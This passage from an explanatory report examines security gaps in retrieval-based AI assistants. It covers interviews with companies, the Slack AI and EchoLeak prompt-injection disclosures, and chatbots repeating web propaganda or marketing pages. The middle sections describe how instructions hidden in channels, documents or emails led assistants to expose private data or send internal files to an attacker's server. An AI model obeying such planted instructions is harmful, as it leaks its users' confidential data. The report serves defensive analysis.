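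This may be reasonable for a prototype that searches documents written by colleagues, but it becomes a gap once the system takes in customers' emails or web pages. It is unclear from the interviews whether the companies would reconsider at that point.

The companies considered security important, but their testing didn't reflect this. Eight relied on people to judge the answers, mostly from experience and without fixed measures. Two had automated tests. Some collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and three tracked the number of requests as a sign of staff acceptance. Brehme and colleagues describe checks of correctness, relevance and tone, but no tests with simulated attacks. User ratings are a poor check on accuracy, since a fluent legal answer that cites an overruled case would probably get a thumbs-up.

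Thirteen interviews cannot establish how common any of this is, and they are better evidence of what developers pay attention to than of how safe their systems are. The researchers recruited companies from their own network, most of them European, and asked to speak to people directly involved in building the systems. People whose projects had failed may have been less willing to take part. The researchers also thank several of the companies by name in the paper, which may have discouraged frank talk about security failures.

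### Slack AI and EchoLeak

Security researchers have shown that hidden instructions can work against commercial products as well as laboratory copies. 商傳媒's *提示注入攻擊威脅企業 AI 代理與 RAG 管道 設計缺陷成駭客目標* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes two of the best-known cases.

In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor disclosed a flaw in Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace messaging service Slack. An attacker could put malicious instructions in a public channel or an uploaded document, and the assistant could then expose data from private channels the attacker had no right to read. That data could include any API keys (secret codes that give programs access to other services) that developers had shared there.

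In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a company's emails and files. By sending an email, an attacker could make Copilot retrieve internal files and transmit their contents to a server the attacker controlled, without the recipient clicking on anything. The flaw has the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

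| | Slack AI | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | August 2024 | June 2025 |
| What the attacker could add | A message in a public channel or an uploaded document | An email |
| What the attacker could obtain | Data from private channels, including API keys | The contents of internal files |

EchoLeak showed that the kind of data theft Greshake and colleagues warned about in 2023 could happen in a product companies were using.

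Permission checks alone do not stop this kind of attack. An employee may be allowed to read both a private file and an email from a stranger, so a check before the search would let the assistant retrieve both. The danger comes from putting them in the same context when the assistant can send information out. If the clinic's assistant searched patients' records together with incoming email, it could be vulnerable even if every receptionist saw only the records she was allowed to see.

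Both disclosures describe what an attacker could have done. 商傳媒 does not report whether either flaw harmed any customers or how Slack and Microsoft responded. EchoLeak's score of 9.3 measures how serious an attack would be, not how many took place.

According to the security firm CrowdStrike, cited in the same article, attackers injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organizations in 2025. Coker reported in 2026 that few prompt injection incidents were known. These reports can both be true if most victims don't disclose the attacks. CrowdStrike's figure, as reported, doesn't separate instructions hidden in retrieved documents from those typed directly into a tool. We also can't calculate an attack rate from it without knowing how many organizations were exposed.

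Laboratory success rates are not a substitute for the missing rate, because they don't reflect how many people attempt an attack or whether a company's own filters stop it. If 60% of attacks succeed in a test, that doesn't mean 60% of companies or conversations are affected.

Disclosed flaws are also a biased sample. Researchers tend to examine famous products, and companies may fix problems they find themselves without announcing them. Slack and Microsoft appear in this history partly because people examined their products, so a lesser-known assistant with no disclosed flaws isn't necessarily safer.

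### False pages on the open web

An assistant that searches the web can pick up propaganda without being hacked. During the news audit, Czech Radio found that ChatGPT and Copilot, when asked why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits, had both used a site that the Czech army's secret service had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. This doesn't show that the site's owners wrote its pages with chatbots in mind.

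*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a 2026 test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They asked questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A good result for a company's chatbot may not carry over to its search page, so it makes sense to test each product separately.

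This is a much better result than the poisoning experiments might suggest. One likely reason is that a well-known propaganda story usually has published rebuttals, which the assistant can also find. True passages also made the attacks much less successful in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory tests. However, Huo's test did not control which pages were retrieved, and the chatbots may also have recognized some of the stories from their training.

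Assistants may be more exposed to bad pages now that they rarely refuse to answer. In earlier NewsGuard tests cited by the EBU and BBC, the share of news questions left unanswered fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% a year later, as chatbots began searching the web. NewsGuard blamed this change for an increase in false answers. The 2026 result suggests that chatbots have since become better at judging what they find, but the size of the improvement is unknown because the tests differed.

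Pages can also influence answers without containing false statements. Many businesses now edit their web pages to make AI assistants more likely to mention them, a practice called generative engine optimization. In the news audit, half the sources in one Gemini answer about the chipmaker Nvidia came from Nvidia itself. The answer called Nvidia's graphics cards the "leading choice for gamers", which the cited page did not support. The German broadcaster DW thought the answer read much like a press release. Nvidia's published marketing was enough to produce this result without an attack on Gemini.

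The NPR test is less reassuring about obscure subjects. Journalists and fact-checkers write about Russian propaganda, but nobody is likely to publish a rebuttal of a false page about one clinic's Saturday hours. An assistant searching the web might find only the clinic's own site and the false page, and have little basis for judging which is correct.
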